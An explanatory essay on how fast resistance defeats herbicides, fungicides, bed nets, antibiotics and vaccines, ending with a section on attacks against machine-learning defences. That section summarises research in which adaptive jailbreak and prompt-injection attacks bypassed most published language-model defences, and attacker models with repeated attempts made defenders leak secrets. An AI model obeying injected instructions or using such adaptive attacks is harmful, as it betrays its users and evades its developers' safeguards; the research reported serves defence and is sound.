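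That estimate should have been less reassuring than it sounds. If a field has 100 weed seedlings per square metre, each with two copies of the gene, ten hectares hold 20 million copies. By that estimate, one of those copies would be resistant, and farmers were spraying vastly more than ten hectares.

In March 1997, Green Left's *Weeds could develop resistance to Roundup* covered a review by the weed scientist Jonathan Gressel, who saw fewer obstacles to resistance than others had assumed. Scientists had already reported glyphosate-resistant rigid ryegrass in Australia in 1996. Bradshaw and colleagues cite a 1996 conference paper called *Glyphosate resistance in annual ryegrass*, although their abstract says there were no verified cases.

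The experts had focused on the enzyme, but many weeds survive by keeping glyphosate away from it. In one study of horseweed, resistant plants moved up to 85% of the glyphosate into storage compartments in their cells within four hours, compared with 15% in susceptible plants. Some giant ragweed plants lose their sprayed leaves within a day, before the herbicide can spread, and regrow from buds. Palmer amaranth often carries extra copies of the EPSPS gene and makes more of the enzyme than the herbicide can block. Alcántara-de la Cruz and colleagues say that most of the other mechanisms are too weak on their own to protect a weed from the highest doses, but weeds can accumulate several of them over generations.

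### What glyphosate-tolerant crops changed

In 1996, the year of the first resistant weed, American farmers began planting crops that Monsanto had engineered to survive glyphosate, which let them spray whole fields while the crop was growing. The global area of these crops increased from 1.7 million hectares in 1996 to 179 million in 2014 and about 210 million in 2024. Monsanto's patent on glyphosate expired in 2000, and prices fell as other manufacturers entered the market. Many farmers came to rely on glyphosate as their only or main herbicide.

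In the formula from the first section, this raised c, the share of weeds exposed. It also removed other herbicides that would have killed the resistant survivors. Scientists found about one newly resistant species every two years from 1996 to 2003, and about three a year from 2004 to 2019. The total is 62 species, and many populations also resist other herbicides.

Herbicide-tolerant crops sped up resistance in weeds, but weeds also became resistant without them. The first resistant weeds came from Australia, before farmers there grew any of these crops. *Genetically modified (GM) crop use 1996–2024* lists 21 resistant species in Australia and 18 in the United States, although Australia had only 1.35 million hectares of engineered herbicide-tolerant crops in 2024, while such crops cover most of the maize, cotton and soybean land in the United States. Spain also has many resistant weeds and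 no glyphosate-tolerant crops, although the number of weeds found may partly reflect how closely Spanish researchers have looked.

Since 2020, the rate has fallen to about one new species a year. Alcántara-de la Cruz and colleagues think that most of the species able to evolve resistance have already done so. Species counts are a poor measure of how much land is affected. The database has only two entries for sourgrass in Brazil, but national surveys found more than 2,500 resistant populations.

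Glyphosate may also become less effective against weeds with no confirmed resistance. *Study: Glyphosate's Control Over Weeds is Substantially Declining*, an article in the trade news outlet Laboratory Equipment, describes an analysis of field trials on seven American weeds. Most became harder to control within two or three years, and within a decade they responded up to 31.6% less. Velvetleaf and lambsquarters followed the same trend, although nobody has confirmed a resistant population of either. They may be evolving weak resistance that standard tests miss, but the researchers also suggested that changes in climate could be responsible.

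The experts were partly right about glyphosate. Relative to the area treated, weeds have evolved resistance to it at a low to moderate rate compared with other widely used herbicides. But the experts were wrong to expect that resistance would stay rare however much farmers sprayed.

### Fungicides with one target or many

Until about 1970, most fungicides attacked many processes in the fungal cell. These multi-site fungicides stay on the surface of the plant and have to be there before the fungus arrives. *Molecular Mechanisms Underlying Fungicide Resistance in Citrus Postharvest Green Mold* notes that resistance to them has failed to evolve in some cases despite extensive use, because a fungus would need to protect many processes at once. However, the laboratory strain of potato blight described in the first section did become resistant to mancozeb, a multi-site fungicide.

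Single-site fungicides, which came into use from the late 1960s, block one protein. Many move inside the plant and can cure an infection that has already started, so growers had good reasons to switch from multi-site products. The modelling study *The Emergence of Resistance to Fungicides* assumes that a typical multi-site product is too weak to control disease by itself. But a change in one protein can be enough to make a single-site product ineffective.

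How quickly a fungicide fails depends on how much protection each mutation gives the fungus. The QoI fungicides, which stop fungal cells from producing energy, usually fail because of the same single change in a protein called cytochrome *b*. In the fungus that causes Septoria leaf blotch of wheat, this change arose independently at least four times. The azoles also have one target, an enzyme that fungi need for their cell membranes, but each mutation in it gives the Septoria fungus only a little protection. Hawkins and colleagues describe how the fungus accumulated these mutations one after another, so the azoles lost their effect in steps.

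The European Union requires a resistance risk assessment for every fungicide. A widely used method rates the fungicide, the pathogen and the farming system as low, moderate or high risk and multiplies the scores. *Evaluation of a matrix to calculate fungicide resistance risk* (Grimmer, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2013) compared these scores with 67 first cases of resistance in Europe. The scores explained 72.8% of the variation in how many years passed before resistance was detected, but only 25.8% among single-site fungicides. Most of the method's success therefore seems to come from separating single-site from multi-site products, which helps little when nearly all new products are single-site.

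The same group then looked for measurable traits that predict how long resistance takes to appear. Grimmer, van den Bosch and colleagues (2014), in *Fungicide resistance risk assessment based on traits associated with the rate of pathogen evolution*, collected 61 European cases involving single-site fungicides. Resistance took from 2 to 24 years to appear, and a model that combined traits of the pathogen, fungicide and farming system explained 61% of the variation. According to slides by Grimmer (2022), one trait explained 42% of the variation by itself (after a square-root transformation of the delay). This trait was the number of latent periods that fit into a year, where a latent period is the time from infection until the fungus produces new spores. Pathogens with more of these cycles per year tended to become resistant sooner.

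Unlike the older scores, the trait model can assess a fungicide with a new target before any resistance to it exists. But both studies include only pathogens that became resistant. They can therefore help estimate how soon resistance will appear if it does, but can't identify which fungicides will escape it.

As of February 2026, the European and Mediterranean Plant Protection Organization's database listed 479 cases of resistance to fungicides, 454 to herbicides and 245 to insecticides (EPPO, 2026).

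### Treated bed nets

A treated bed net has insecticide in or on its fibres and kills mosquitoes that try to reach the sleeper. For decades, every treated net used a pyrethroid. Scientists reported pyrethroid resistance in the malaria mosquito *Anopheles gambiae* in Côte d'Ivoire in 1993, years before health programmes began handing out nets on a large scale. Farm spraying and earlier use of DDT probably caused this resistance.

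Nets then added to the selection pressure. In the Malian village of Selinkenyi, a related mosquito, *Anopheles coluzzii*, lacked the local *kdr* mutation until 2006, when the two species interbred more than usual. Their hybrids normally do badly, but a major campaign with treated nets was starting in Mali at the time, and hybrids with the resistance genes survived and passed them on.

Manufacturers responded by adding a second ingredient. Piperonyl butoxide (PBO) blocks the enzymes that many resistant mosquitoes use to break down pyrethroids. Pyriproxyfen makes female mosquitoes infertile. Chlorfenapyr kills by disrupting energy production in the mosquito's cells, so a change in the sodium channel offers no protection. The mosquito's enzymes have to convert chlorfenapyr into its active form. Some of the enzymes that break down pyrethroids may do this, which would make certain pyrethroid-resistant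 mosquitoes easier to kill with it.

Three large trials tested these nets in places where mosquitoes resisted pyrethroids. Each trial randomly assigned whole villages or groups of hamlets to one kind of net, because a net that kills mosquitoes also protects the neighbours. In the first, published in *The Lancet* in 2018, Protopopoff and colleagues gave PBO nets or ordinary nets to 48 areas in the Muleba district of Tanzania, and sprayed house walls in half of the areas in each group. After nine months, 29% of children in areas with PBO nets had malaria parasites, compared with 42% in areas with ordinary nets.

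The other two trials were both published in *The Lancet*. Mosha and colleagues (2022) tested all three new ingredients in 84 areas of Tanzania's Misungwi district and checked children for infection. Accrombessi and colleagues (2023) tested two of the ingredients in 60 areas of Benin and counted episodes of malaria among about 1,800 children over two years.

| Net | Tanzania: children infected after two years | Benin: malaria episodes per child per year |
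|---|---|---|
| Pyrethroid only | 45.8% | 1.03 |
| Pyrethroid and PBO | 40.7% | not tested |
| Pyrethroid and pyriproxyfen | 37.5% | 0.84 |
| Pyrethroid and chlorfenapyr | 25.6% | 0.56 |

In both countries, only the chlorfenapyr nets were clearly better than ordinary nets. The other differences could have been due to chance. In 2023, the World Health Organization recommended chlorfenapyr nets for areas with pyrethroid resistance.

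Two years of use in part of one district can't show how long chlorfenapyr will last once whole countries depend on it, and there are early signs of possible resistance. Tchouakui and colleagues reported in *Scientific Reports* in 2023 that *Anopheles funestus*, another major malaria mosquito, was still fully susceptible in several African countries, but that some populations of *An. gambiae* survived the test dose more often than expected. Chlorfenapyr acts slowly, and temperature and the mosquito's activity affect the test results, so a few extra survivors are weaker evidence of resistance than they would be for a pyrethroid. These results don't show that the nets have stopped protecting people.

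### Resistance or a worn-out net?

Besides resistance, lost insecticide and holes, a net can also fail because people don't sleep under it. In the Misungwi trial, the share of people using the study nets fell from 72% three months after distribution to 41% after two years. PBO also tends to leave the fabric faster than the pyrethroid does, so a PBO net can become an ordinary pyrethroid net even if the mosquitoes don't become more resistant.

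Entomologists can distinguish resistance in mosquitoes from loss of insecticide in a net by holding mosquitoes against pieces of netting for a few minutes and counting the dead a day later. They need to test new and old netting on both local mosquitoes and a susceptible laboratory strain. The figures below are invented.

| Mosquitoes | Killed by new netting | Killed by three-year-old netting |
|---|---|---|
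| Susceptible laboratory strain | 100% | 60% |
| Local mosquitoes | 30% | 15% |

The new netting has all its insecticide, so the 70% of local mosquitoes that survive it are resistant. The laboratory strain has no resistance, so those that survive the old netting must do so because it has lost insecticide. Replacing the nets with the same product would double the share of local mosquitoes killed, but only to 30%. This test doesn't detect holes, which need a separate inspection.

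The trials compared nets of roughly the same age, so ordinary wear can't explain the advantage of chlorfenapyr nets after two years. But the advantage may be partly due to differences in how fast each ingredient disappeared or how long people kept each kind of net.

### New mutations or old ones?

Insecticide resistance can come from new mutations or from variants that existed before the insecticide was used, and sometimes both occur in a single gene. Australian sheep blowflies resist organophosphate insecticides through changes in one enzyme. Hawkins and colleagues describe blowflies that collectors had pinned before these insecticides came into use. Some already had mutations that protect against malathion, but none had the mutation that protects against diazinon. Without insecticide, the diazinon mutation harms the flies more than the malathion mutations do, which may be why it was absent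 or too rare to find.

*Multiple modes of convergent adaptation in the spread of glyphosate-resistant Amaranthus tuberculatus* found that glyphosate resistance in waterhemp, an American weed, had evolved separately in some places and arrived from elsewhere in others. A farmer who manages resistance well can therefore still get resistant weeds from a neighbour's fields.

When resistant variants already exist, scientists can look for them before a product goes on sale. In 31 Australian populations of rigid ryegrass that had never been exposed to a herbicide, an average of 0.4% of plants survived the recommended dose of an ACCase inhibitor, a type of grass herbicide. From that starting point, half the population would be resistant within three generations at 90% exposure, according to the formula from the first section. That is about three years for this annual weed. The real process would probably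 differ because several genes may be involved, but such a survey would have given good reason to expect early resistance.

Scientists can try to produce new resistance mutations before they appear in the field. In one experiment, they used ultraviolet light to cause mutations in a wheat fungus and exposed it to SDHIs, then a new class of single-site fungicides. One of the resulting mutations later turned up in the field. The experiment did not predict another form of resistance, in which field strains pumped out more of the fungicide. Similarly, the thale cress experiment revealed little about weeds that keep glyphosate away from the enzyme it targets.

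Resistance is easier to track when the same mutation arises repeatedly. Most QoI resistance comes from one change in cytochrome *b*, so a DNA test developed in one country will usually work in another. Azole resistance is harder to track this way because it involves many combinations of mutations.

A survey that finds no resistant individuals is weak evidence that a product will keep working. Scientists would have to test about three million plants to have a 95% chance of finding a resistant type that makes up one in a million. If the product is used heavily, even a type that rare can soon take over.

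## Why do drugs lose their effect in years when most vaccines last for decades?

Resistance to new antibiotics and pesticides often appears within a few years, but most childhood vaccines have remained effective for decades. This is surprising, because a vaccine that stops a pathogen from multiplying should favour resistant strains just as a drug does.

### How soon resistance appeared

Kennedy and Read compared drugs and vaccines by the time from a product's introduction to the first detection of a resistant human pathogen. They included the vaccines that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention then recommended, plus smallpox vaccine, but treated influenza vaccine separately. Among the included vaccines, resistance had emerged only to those against hepatitis B, pneumococcus and pertussis (whooping cough).

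Some of Kennedy and Read's dates are open to dispute. For pertussis, they used the first record of a strain without pertactin, a protein in the vaccine. But Mooi and colleagues had reported in 1998 that the bacterium's pertactin had changed in the Netherlands, possibly because of vaccination, which would give an earlier date. The drug dates come from McClure and Day's 2014 paper, *A theoretical examination of the relative importance of evolution management*, in which they warn against reading much into any single date. Kennedy and Read think the overall pattern would hold after such corrections.

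In *Derivation of a Precise and Consistent Timeline for Antibiotic Development*, Stennett, Back and Race (2022) found that earlier timelines often disagreed, partly because some didn't define when a drug came into use or whether a laboratory result counted as resistance. They searched the literature on 38 classes of antibiotic and used the same definitions for all of them. They measured from when doctors first treated an infection with the drug to the first report of resistant bacteria from a patient.

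| Years from first use to first resistant bacteria in a patient | Antibiotic classes |
|---|---|
| 0–1 | 7 |
| 2–5 | 14 |
| 6–10 | 7 |
| 11–20 | 5 |
| More than 20 | 3 |
| None reported by 2022 | 2 |

The median gap is 4 years for the 36 classes with reported resistance, or 4.5 years if the other two are counted as lasting longer than that. The drugs remain useful for longer than these gaps.

McClure and Day put the average life of an antimalarial drug at 5 years and the average wait for a new one at 8.3 years. In their model, doctors use one drug at a time and switch when resistance passes a threshold. With these averages, an effective drug would be available about 60% of the time, in stretches of about 13 years. The stretches would average about 45 years if each drug lasted two years longer, but only about 24 if new drugs arrived two years sooner. Either change makes it more likely that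 the next drug arrives before the current one fails, but only the first also adds two years to every drug in the sequence.

### How common antibiotic resistance is now

About one in six laboratory-confirmed bacterial infections in 2023 was resistant to antibiotics, according to WHO's *Global antibiotic resistance surveillance report 2025* (2025). That figure is the median (17.2%) of the resistant shares WHO estimated for 93 combinations of infection type, bacterium and antibiotic.

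The resistant shares behind that median vary widely. In bloodstream infections, 44.8% of *Escherichia coli* and 55.2% of *Klebsiella pneumoniae* were resistant to third-generation cephalosporins. PAHO's *WHO warns of widespread resistance to common antibiotics worldwide* (2025) describes these drugs as the first-choice treatment. In gonorrhoea, 75% of infections were resistant to ciprofloxacin but only 0.3% to ceftriaxone. The regional median was about one in three in South-East Asia and the Eastern Mediterranean, and one in eleven in the Western Pacific.

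WHO could follow resistance trends from 2018 to 2023 for only 16 combinations of bacterium and antibiotic. Resistance rose in 40% of them, with relative increases of 5% to 15% a year. Methicillin resistance in *S. aureus* fell by about 2.5% a year.

Countries that tested fewer patients tended to report more resistance. Some may really have more, but their samples often come from large hospitals, where patients are sicker and other treatments have already failed. WHO adjusted its estimates for differences in coverage but still warns of bias. WHO still cited the 2023 figure in *More countries have antimicrobial resistance plans but patients still lack testing* (2026).

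The review *Advancements in alternative approaches to address antimicrobial resistance in bacterial pneumonia* cites estimates linking bacterial resistance to 4.71 million deaths in 2021, 1.14 million of them directly attributable to it.

### Why it helps to act early

Doctors usually prescribe a drug after a patient falls ill, when the pathogen has already multiplied enormously. A vaccine prepares the immune system before the pathogen arrives. Kennedy and Read argue that this earlier protection makes resistance to vaccines less likely to arise and to spread.

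Vaccination makes resistance less likely to arise because it leaves fewer pathogens to mutate. Suppose a resistance mutation occurs once in 100 million copies of a pathogen. An infection that reaches a billion copies before treatment would contain about ten mutants. If vaccination held the infection to a million copies, only about one infection in a hundred would contain any. Vaccines have achieved reductions of this size in animals. In a rodent experiment that Kennedy and Read cite, vaccination cut the peak number of tuberculosis bacteria by a factor of 100 to 100,000. In monkeys, measles vaccination cut the amount of virus at least a thousandfold.

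Acting early also limits the spread of mutants that are only slightly resistant. A patient may already be infectious when they start taking a drug, so a mutant that survives a little longer has more time to infect someone else. A vaccinated person's immune system often clears both ordinary and slightly resistant strains before they can spread, so slight resistance gives no advantage. Early action can therefore block the kind of gradual adaptation that let the Septoria fungus overcome the azoles.

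People sometimes take drugs early too. HIV routinely became resistant to zidovudine when infected patients took it alone. Health workers who took the same drug just after exposure to HIV cut their risk of infection fivefold, which gave the virus far fewer chances to evolve. But early use can favor resistant strains that are already circulating, because the drug stops only their competitors.

### Why it helps to attack many sites

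A drug often blocks a single step in a pathogen's chemistry, whereas a vaccine usually prompts the immune system to attack several sites on each of several proteins. After a tetanus booster, for example, a healthy person can have about 100 different antibodies against the vaccine.

A pathogen would need changes at many of these sites to escape completely, and it is very unlikely to acquire them together. Doctors use the same principle when they give several drugs at once for tuberculosis or HIV.

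Different people also make different antibodies, which slows the spread of any mutant that escapes. Suppose each infected person would infect five others if nobody were immune, and 90% of people have had a vaccine that fully protects them against the ordinary strain. That strain infects an average of 0.5 people per case and dies out. A mutant that can also infect one vaccinated person in ten infects 0.95 people per case, so it dies out as well. If everyone had the same antibodies, a mutant that escaped them in one person would escape them in everyone, and each case would infect five people.

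In laboratory experiments, measles virus and poliovirus can both escape a single antibody, although neither has escaped its vaccine. Influenza viruses also readily escape single antibodies, but they escape far less often when researchers combine several different ones. Because these experiments compare one antibody with many against the same virus, they suggest that the number of sites targeted matters in itself.

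Some antibiotics fit the pattern too. Tyrothricin damages bacteria in several ways at once, and Stennett and colleagues found no report of resistance in patients since doctors began using it in 1941, though it has probably helped that doctors apply it only to the skin. Vancomycin and its relatives have a single target but lasted 29 years before resistance appeared. No gene directly encodes that target, which is part of the bacterial cell wall, so bacteria could not easily change it by mutation. Resistance came instead through genes that originated in the microbes that make these antibiotics. As with crop resistance, a countermeasure with only one target can last if that target is hard to change.

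Kennedy and Read also modelled the two features and found that together they delayed resistance substantially more than either did alone.

### Could something else explain the difference?

Both viruses and bacteria evolve resistance to drugs, though people tend to associate drugs with bacteria and vaccines with viruses. Influenza and herpes viruses became resistant to antiviral drugs within a few years of the drugs' approval, and HIV and hepatitis C virus can become resistant within a single patient. Several bacteria have evolved resistance to drugs but not to vaccines. The difference between drugs and vaccines therefore doesn't seem to arise because bacteria evolve resistance more easily than viruses.

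The biologist Angela McLean proposed another explanation in the 1990s. Measles, polio and smallpox infected people for thousands of years without escaping the immunity that infection produces, so a vaccine that produces similar immunity should also last. Kennedy and Read think this doesn't explain why the immunity is so hard to escape, since antibiotics also kill many strains and still lose their effect.

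Herd immunity, the protection that vaccinated people give others by not passing on an infection, also reduces the number of pathogens. But it takes time to build up, so it can't explain why vaccines outlast drugs in their early years. In Massachusetts, pertussis cases fell a hundredfold only after 20 years of routine vaccination.

Developers may have mainly produced vaccines against pathogens that were unlikely to escape them, and this explanation is harder to rule out. HIV, hepatitis C virus and malaria parasites vary greatly, which is one reason scientists have struggled to make vaccines against them. Comparing vaccines in use leaves out most of these failures. Kennedy and Read acknowledge the possibility but suggest that their two features would explain such a bias too, because candidates without them would tend to fail before reaching the market. Even if they are right, the long record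 of existing vaccines does not guarantee that a vaccine against a more variable pathogen would last.

### Vaccines that pathogens may have escaped

If the argument is right, vaccines that have lost effect through evolution should lack at least one of the two features. Kennedy and Read (2018) reviewed six suspected cases in *Why the evolution of vaccine resistance is less of a concern*. They had already used five of these cases to test the argument in 2017.

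#### Marek's disease

Marek's disease virus causes paralysis and tumours in chickens. Farmers began vaccinating against it in 1970, and less than a decade later vaccinated flocks had outbreaks. As the virus evolved, two generations of vaccine eventually became less effective. These vaccines prevented disease but did not act early enough to prevent infection, so the virus could multiply to large numbers in vaccinated birds and spread to others.

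The resistant strains also cause more severe disease in unvaccinated birds, but vaccinated birds infected with them do better than unvaccinated birds infected with ordinary strains. In the United States, losses from the disease at slaughter kept falling, and newer vaccines control it.

#### *Yersinia ruckeri*

The mutations in *Yersinia ruckeri*, described in the first section, seemed to show that a vaccine can provoke several kinds of immune attack and still fail after one change in the pathogen. In 2017, Kennedy and Read concluded that this vaccine lacked the benefit of multiple targets.

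The evidence in their 2018 review weakens this case. A fish's protection comes almost entirely from antibodies to the bacterium's cell wall, which does not necessarily differ between the old and new types. In one experiment, commercial vaccines worked less well against a new type than an old one, but a different vaccine gave the opposite result. Another experiment showed no consistent difference. Strains vary in how easily they infect vaccinated fish, but the mutations that Kennedy and Read first emphasised may not be the reason.

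#### Pneumococcus

The first widely used pneumococcal conjugate vaccine covered 7 of the more than 90 types of the bacterium. It prompted antibodies only to the bacterium's sugar coat, not to several independent targets, so a bacterium could escape all the antibodies in one step by acquiring the coat of a type the vaccine didn't cover.

Serotype replacement, in which uncovered types become more common, has a different cause. The types compete to live in people's noses and throats, so a vaccine that removes seven of them can leave room for others. Even a vaccine that acted early and attacked every covered type at many sites would still leave room for the uncovered ones. Measles virus has no separate types, and polio vaccine covers all the known types of poliovirus, so replacement can't undermine either vaccine.

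Replacement was strong among bacteria that people carried harmlessly but only moderate in invasive disease, in which the bacteria reach the blood or other normally sterile parts of the body. The total rate of invasive disease in the United States kept falling after vaccination began. In 2010, a vaccine covering six more types replaced the first and prevented about 30,000 additional cases in its first three years.

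#### Hepatitis B

Protection from the hepatitis B vaccine depends almost entirely on one site, just nine amino acids long, on the virus's surface protein. Any one of several mutations can change this site enough for the virus to escape. Soon after vaccination began, researchers found the virus in 44 vaccinated people in a large trial. Kennedy and Read identify multiple targets as the feature this vaccine lacked.

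Most suspected escape mutants have come from babies born to infected mothers or from liver transplant patients. The virus had infected these people before the vaccine could protect them, so the vaccine often lacked the advantage of acting early, too. In vaccinated populations, the prevalence of these mutants has stayed stable or declined. In one experiment, a suspected mutant made unvaccinated chimpanzees ill but couldn't infect vaccinated ones. Escape mutations may make the virus less able to grow or spread, or a mutant that escapes one person's immunity may still be vulnerable to another's.

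#### Pertussis

Many countries replaced the original pertussis vaccine, made from whole bacteria, with acellular vaccines that contain only a few bacterial proteins. The bacteria therefore need to change fewer proteins to escape immunity. They may also have more chances to do so, because acellular vaccines protect against disease but may not prevent infection or transmission.

Strains without pertactin then became more common in several countries. Patients with these strains are more likely to be vaccinated than other whooping cough patients, as expected if vaccination favours the strains. The strains also outcompete ordinary ones in vaccinated mice but lose to them in unvaccinated mice. This is good evidence that the vaccine selects for strains without pertactin, and that lacking it is a disadvantage in unvaccinated hosts. It doesn't show that resistance caused the return of whooping cough,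 which waning immunity and changes in transmission might explain entirely.

### Is vaccine resistance just harder to find?

Scientists can usually confirm drug resistance by growing a pathogen with the drug in a laboratory dish. Vaccine resistance is harder to test because it depends on the immune system of a vaccinated host. With farm animals, researchers can infect vaccinated and unvaccinated groups with old and new strains. For human vaccines, they mostly compare the strains found in vaccinated and unvaccinated patients, or before and after vaccination began.

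The table gives Kennedy and Read's summary of the animal experiments and of the effect that resistance had on disease in the population.

| Pathogen | Do animal experiments support resistance? | Effect on total disease |
|---|---|---|
| Hepatitis B virus | No (chimpanzees) | Extremely small |
| Pneumococcus | Nobody has tested this | Slight increase |
| Pertussis bacterium | Yes, for loss of pertactin (mice) | Unknown |
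| *Yersinia ruckeri* | Mixed results (fish) | Unknown |
| Avian metapneumovirus | Yes (turkeys) | Unknown |
| Marek's disease virus | Yes (chickens) | Large increase |

The clearest experiment on avian metapneumovirus, which causes respiratory disease in poultry, compared an old Italian strain with one from a vaccinated flock that had become ill. Vaccinated turkeys got sicker from the newer strain and shed it for longer. The two strains behaved alike in unvaccinated turkeys, so the newer one must have been better at withstanding the vaccine, not simply more harmful.

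The gap between drugs and vaccines probably looks larger than it is because resistance to drugs is detected sooner. Scientists found bacteria that could destroy penicillin before doctors could prescribe it. In four of the six vaccine cases, resistance was suspected only after outbreaks in vaccinated populations. A resistant strain that caused little disease might have spread unnoticed for years. But if the measles or polio vaccines had stopped working, there would have been obvious epidemics, so poor detection can't explain their decades of success.

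Vaccine resistance has also done less harm so far than drug resistance. A drug can be useless against a fully resistant infection, but vaccination has continued to reduce disease in the well-documented cases of vaccine resistance. Serious vaccine resistance can be harder to deal with, though, because a doctor can switch one patient's drug, whereas a new vaccine may have to reach millions of people.

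### Influenza changes without vaccination

Influenza vaccine often needs a new composition because the virus changes, which it can do even without vaccination. Most protective antibodies attach to haemagglutinin, a protein that the virus uses to enter cells. People who recover from influenza have antibodies to the strain that infected them. A mutant with a slightly different haemagglutinin can infect some of these people again, so it spreads more easily than its parent. These small changes accumulate, a process called antigenic drift. Two influenza viruses can also exchange whole gene segments when they infect the same host, which can produce a much larger change.

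Measles virus mutates about as fast as other viruses of its kind, so a slow mutation rate can't explain why its vaccine has lasted. Laboratory work that Kennedy and Read cite suggests that measles virus tolerates fewer changes than influenza virus does in the proteins that antibodies recognise. How long a vaccine lasts therefore depends on whether the sites it targets can change without harming the virus, as well as on how many sites there are.

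Kennedy and Read's choice to treat influenza separately is reasonable if the question is how often vaccination causes resistance. But influenza is an important exception when estimating how long one version of a vaccine will protect people, because the vaccine loses effect when the virus changes, whatever the cause.

### A test from Covid-19

In November 2020, shortly before mass vaccination began, Kennedy and Read proposed using samples from Covid-19 vaccine trials to estimate the risk of resistance. According to Penn State's *Could SARS-CoV-2 evolve resistance to COVID-19 vaccines?* (2020), they wanted to measure how varied each person's immune response was and how much virus vaccinated people carried, and to compare the genomes of viruses from vaccinated and unvaccinated participants. A narrow immune response, or a lot of virus in vaccinated people, would be a warning sign of resistance.

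Scientists were able to compare narrow and broad immunity to SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes Covid-19. Monoclonal antibodies are made in a laboratory, and each attaches to one site, in this case on the spike protein that the virus uses to enter cells. The US Food and Drug Administration authorised several of these treatments and later stopped their use as variants became resistant to them.

| Treatment | Authorised | Use stopped | Main variants responsible |
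|---|---|---|---|
| Bamlanivimab | November 2020 | April 2021 | Several early variants |
| Casirivimab with imdevimab | November 2020 | January 2022 | Omicron |
| Sotrovimab | May 2021 | April 2022 | Omicron BA.2 |
| Tixagevimab with cilgavimab | December 2021 | January 2023 | Later Omicron variants |
| Bebtelovimab | February 2022 | November 2022 | Omicron BQ.1 and BQ.1.1 |

The three single antibodies lasted between 5 and 10 months, and the two pairs lasted about 14 months. Doctors gave tixagevimab with cilgavimab to vulnerable people before any exposure to the virus, so early use alone did not keep the combination effective. Few people received any of these antibodies, so their use probably did little to spread the variants that escaped them. Immunity from infection and vaccination and changes that made the virus more infectious are more likely causes.

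The Covid-19 vaccines lost effect partly because the virus changed and partly because immunity waned. Andrews and colleagues separated these effects in a 2022 *New England Journal of Medicine* study of symptomatic Covid-19 in England. They compared vaccination among people who tested positive and those who tested negative while Delta and Omicron were both circulating. The table shows the effectiveness of two doses of the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine.

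| Time since second dose | Against Delta | Against Omicron |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 weeks | 90.9% | 65.5% |
| 25 weeks or more | 62.7% | 8.8% |

COVID-19 vaccine effectiveness against the Delta variant fell by 28 percentage points over time. Since the variant was the same, the drop was mostly due to waning immunity. Soon after vaccination, effectiveness was 25 points lower against Omicron than against Delta, mostly due to changes in the virus, because the time since the dose was the same. These comparisons don't perfectly separate waning from viral change, since people vaccinated early differed from those vaccinated later, and some unvaccinated people had immunity from infection.

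Protection against severe disease declined less. Lauring and colleagues reported in the *BMJ* in 2022 that two doses of an mRNA vaccine were 85% effective against hospital admission with Delta and 65% with Omicron in the United States. A third dose raised protection against Omicron to 86%, although the vaccine was still based on the original spike. T cells, which destroy infected cells, may explain some of this protection. They recognise many fragments of the spike, most of which were unchanged in Omicron. They also act after infection has begun, so a variant that escaped them might gain little advantage in spreading.

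The COVID-19 evidence supports the 2017 account, since antibody treatments aimed at one or two sites became useless while vaccines that provoked a broader response kept much of their value. The account also fits the vaccines' weaker protection against infection, because vaccinated people could still catch and transmit the virus. But Omicron appeared less than a year after mass vaccination began, with more than 30 changes in its spike protein. One leading hypothesis is that these changes accumulated during a long infection in someone with a weakened immune system. If so, a pathogen can sometimes collect many escape mutations one by one, and the small chance of acquiring them all at once is less reassuring than it seems.

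## How long do defences of machine-learning systems hold against attackers who study them?

People who attack AI systems can also get past a defence one step at a time, and unlike a virus, they learn from failed attempts.

Attacks on machine-learning systems take several forms. An adversarial example is an input, often an image, that an attacker alters slightly to make a model misclassify it. A jailbreak is a way of presenting a request so that a model gives output its developer trained it to withhold. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in something a model reads for someone else, such as an email, and the model follows them.

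Few defences against these attacks have a record of how long they worked in practice, as pesticides and resistance genes do. Researchers usually test a defence soon after publication, so most of the evidence is about whether skilled attackers can break it and how much work that takes.

### Image classifiers, 2017–2020

In 2017, Carlini and Wagner tested ten published methods for detecting adversarial examples and got past all ten. The next year, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted. They defeated six completely and one partly, and released their results about three months before the conference opened. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues broke 13 more defences.

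The inventors had tested these defences, but often with attacks that weren't designed to defeat them. The defences had not changed, so the weaknesses found later had been there from the start.

### Twelve defences for language models

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (October 2025) argue that research on language models has repeated this mistake. Developers often test a defence against a fixed collection of old jailbreaks, or with a general-purpose attack program given little computing time. Nasr and colleagues, several of whom work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, instead adapted their attacks to each of 12 recent defences. The paper appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2026.

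| Kind of defence | Name | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions to the model | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | above 95% |
| Extra instructions to the model | RPO | 96% to 98% |
| Further training on attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ | 100% |
| Further training on attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Separate filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | above 90% |
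| Separate filter | PIGuard | 71% |
| Check that relies on a secret | MELON | 76%, or 95% with full knowledge of the defence |
| Check that relies on a secret | Data Sentinel | bypassed in every case |

Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. MetaSecAlign, for example, let through 2% of attacks in a static test. Attackers may not always need to know how a defence works. Against MELON, an automated search reached a 76% success rate without that knowledge, by trying attacks and using the results to choose the next ones.

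Nasr and colleagues also ran an online competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of tests, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants collectively found a successful attack in every case. This doesn't show that a typical participant would beat the software.

Nasr and colleagues did not measure how long any defence lasted in use. They assumed that attackers had plenty of computing power and explicitly set aside how hard each defence was to break. A defence that took a month to break would therefore look no better in their table than one that took ten minutes. The attackers also saw information that outsiders may not get, such as a filter's confidence score. The tests differed between defences, so PIGuard is not necessarily the strongest of the 12, despite its 71%. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

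Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) had a similar result in an earlier study, *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*. They bypassed all eight defences they tested, with attack success rates above 50%.

### What more attempts change

Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, measured how much the number of attempts matters. In each of 21 scenarios, one AI model had a job to do, such as assessing a scientific paper, and another tried to make it break a rule, such as by revealing a password. The attacker controlled part of the text that the defender read. It had up to 15 attempts and could see the results of earlier ones, but the defender had no memory of them. Three models each played both roles, in 945 contests.

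| Defender | Broken on the first attempt | Broken within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

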